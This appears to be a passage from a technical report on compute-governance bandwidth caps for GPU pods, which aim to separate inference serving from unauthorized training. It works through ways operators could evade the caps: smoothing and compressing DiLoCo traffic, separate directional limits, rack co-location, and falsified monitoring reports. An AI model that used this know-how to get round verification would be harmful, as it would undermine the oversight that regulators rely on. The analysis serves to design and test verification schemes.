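Image traffic came close to the cap even in this small test, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Short videos used less bandwidth because the GPUs took much longer to make each one. A pod of 128 GPUs has 32 times as many as the test cluster, so at the same rate per GPU, its image traffic would far exceed 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods to text and supervising those that handle images or video more closely.

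The prototype also detected an attempt to evade it with DiLoCo. Synchronising every 500 steps reduced the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alert.

A more careful operator could avoid such bursts by spreading the traffic evenly. The ordinary run would take about 83 minutes to send its 10 TB at 2 GB/s. If the DiLoCo run spread its 100 GB over the same period, it would average 20 MB/s, still well above the cap. With the 100-fold compression that Scher and Thiergart assume, it would average 0.2 MB/s and fall below the cap. These figures are for a model with 8 billion weights, and a larger model would have proportionally more to send.

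The tests did not include the serving arrangements that cause the most difficulty. The models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs, and the tests used no stored caches or transfers from prefill to decode servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether the limit would restrict reinforcement learning or training on a small set of added weights. They say the operator could easily falsify reports from their monitoring software, which ran on the operator's own machines.

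### Removing the wrapping

Most of the 380 Mb/s in the DeepSeek example is wrapping around the tokens, which an operator could add outside the pod so that only the tokens cross the boundary. A suitable place for the boundary is behind the gateway where the service decrypts users' requests, which is also where *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests putting its recording device.

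This would reduce the output to 4 Mb/s, but only if the pod puts many tokens in each network packet, since a packet's headers are many times larger than a token. At about 21 tokens per second for each user, the pod would be writing some 11,000 answers at once. One new token for every answer takes up 24 kB in total, or about 16 ordinary packets. The tokens also need a fixed order or a short label to show which answer they belong to. A 14-bit label on each token would raise the total to about 7 Mb/s.

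Users would notice little difference, so the main burden would be the engineering work. But at 1 Mb/s, a decode pod could still run at only a quarter of DeepSeek's rate, and a prefill pod at a twentieth. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could reduce text to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the prefill pod would need about 1.2 Mb/s to match DeepSeek's rate. Compression that strong would probably require running another language model on each side of the boundary, which would use computing power and add delay.

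### Keeping prefill and decode together

If each pod runs both prefill and decode, the caches never leave it. DeepSeek's service needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode. With the same proportions, a pod of 16 servers would receive about 8.4 Mb/s of bare tokens and send 2.3 Mb/s.

DeepSeek's arrangement wouldn't fit in a pod of 128 GPUs, because it uses 32 for prefill and 144 for decode. An operator could reduce the decode group to 96, and the SGLang team's good results with 72 suggest that the loss might be modest. Or the operator could enlarge the pod to 176 GPUs, which would also give anyone training inside it 38% more computing power. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, a pod of 128 would need about six years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a somewhat larger pod would not make a large training run practical. Training smaller models and fine-tuning would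 be possible at either size.

The operator would also lose the benefits of moving caches around the data centre. Pods couldn't share stored caches, so a follow-up question would have to return to the same pod or go through prefill again. The operator also couldn't put prefill and decode in separate pods with different chips, an arrangement that gained about 15% at equal cost in *Prefill-as-a-Service*.

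### Setting each direction separately

Scher and Thiergart suggest different limits for incoming and outgoing data. This suits text services, which usually receive more tokens than they generate. The mixed pod above could work with 10 Mb/s in and 3 Mb/s out. Reduced-communication training needs 105 Mb/s in each direction, so the outgoing limit would make it about 35 times slower. With a limit of 10 Mb/s in each direction, it would be only about 10 times slower.

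The tighter limit makes the service less flexible. A workload with short questions and long answers, such as difficult reasoning problems, would need most of its bandwidth in the other direction. The operator would have to ask for new limits when demand changed, or leave some GPUs idle.

Separate limits on sending and receiving could even allow caches to move from prefill to decode. A prefill pod could send data quickly but receive it slowly, and a decode pod could do the reverse. Ordinary data-parallel training would be slow in either kind of pod, because each copy of the model has to send and receive large updates. The operator could no longer switch machines between prefill and decode as demand changes, since each pod's limits would depend on its role.

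Reinforcement learning could still run under these rules if the trainers fit in one pod. The trainers would occupy the "prefill" pod and the generators the "decode" pods. At 120 GB/s, a terabyte of new weights would reach a decode pod in about eight seconds. In the other direction, 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each amount to only 170 megabits as bare tokens, which a single decode pod could send in 43 seconds at 4 Mb/s. Inspectors would therefore have to check what is sent in the fast direction, or at least count complete weight deliveries, which would make the system much less simple.

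### Raising the limit

A limit of about 25 Mb/s would let DeepSeek's input through if it were sent as bare tokens, but would make reduced-communication training only about four times slower. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit of 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute, for a pod of 72 GPUs in a single GB200 rack.

The company estimates that text prompts would need 5 to 6 MB/s, including their wrapping, and that prompts with many images would need 30 to 60 MB/s. A limit of 125 MB/s would cover both and would hardly affect ordinary services. But it is almost ten times the 13.1 MB/s that reduced-communication training needs in Scher and Thiergart's example.

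Lucid Computing relies on memory instead, because a rack may be able to serve a model that it lacks the memory to train. The company's example is a model with 60 trillion weights, which it takes to be ten times the size of the largest current models. Training this model would need at least 480 TB of memory, while a rack has 13.5 TB of the fastest kind and 17 TB of slower memory. The operator would therefore have to spread each copy of the model over at least 16 racks and send activations between them.

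The design also makes those transfers difficult. Racks could receive data only through a router that assigns every request to a random rack, so activations would usually arrive at one that doesn't hold the next layers. The company estimates how many times slower training would be as:

slowdown = *r* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* ÷ (*f* × *B*)

Here *r* is the number of tokens per second that a rack could train on without the limit, *S* the number of pipeline stages, *b* the bytes per token at each boundary, *f* the share of racks that hold the right stage, and *B* the bandwidth. With 12,000 tokens per second, 16 stages, 32,768 bytes per token, a share of 1/16 and 125 MB/s, the slowdown is a factor of about 1,500. Compressing the activations to a quarter of their size reduces it to about 370.

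These figures are less certain than the formula makes them look. They come from an appendix generated by an AI research tool, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. If the operator could place racks with the same layers behind one router, random assignment would no longer matter, and with compression the slowdown would fall to a factor of about 25. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to control which racks each router serves and to reshuffle them regularly.

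Random routing also adds computation to serving, because a follow-up question seldom reaches the rack that holds the conversation's cache. Without the cache hits in its February 2025 figures, DeepSeek's service would have had to prefill 2.3 times as many tokens. For coding agents that could reuse 96% of their input, it would be 25 times as many. The increase from random routing would be smaller, because each rack could still cache text that many users share, such as an application's standard instructions.

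The higher limit offers almost no protection for models that fit in a single rack. Lucid Computing estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B would take between 3.2 and 6.5 TB, less than half of the rack's fastest memory. It also estimates that a rack could perform 288 quadrillion operations per second in training, five to six times as many as a pod in Meta's run. At that speed, reduced-communication training would need about 74 MB/s, well below the limit, so many racks could train the model together without the network slowing them down. The company leaves such runs, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one rack, to a later system that would recompute samples of the declared work.
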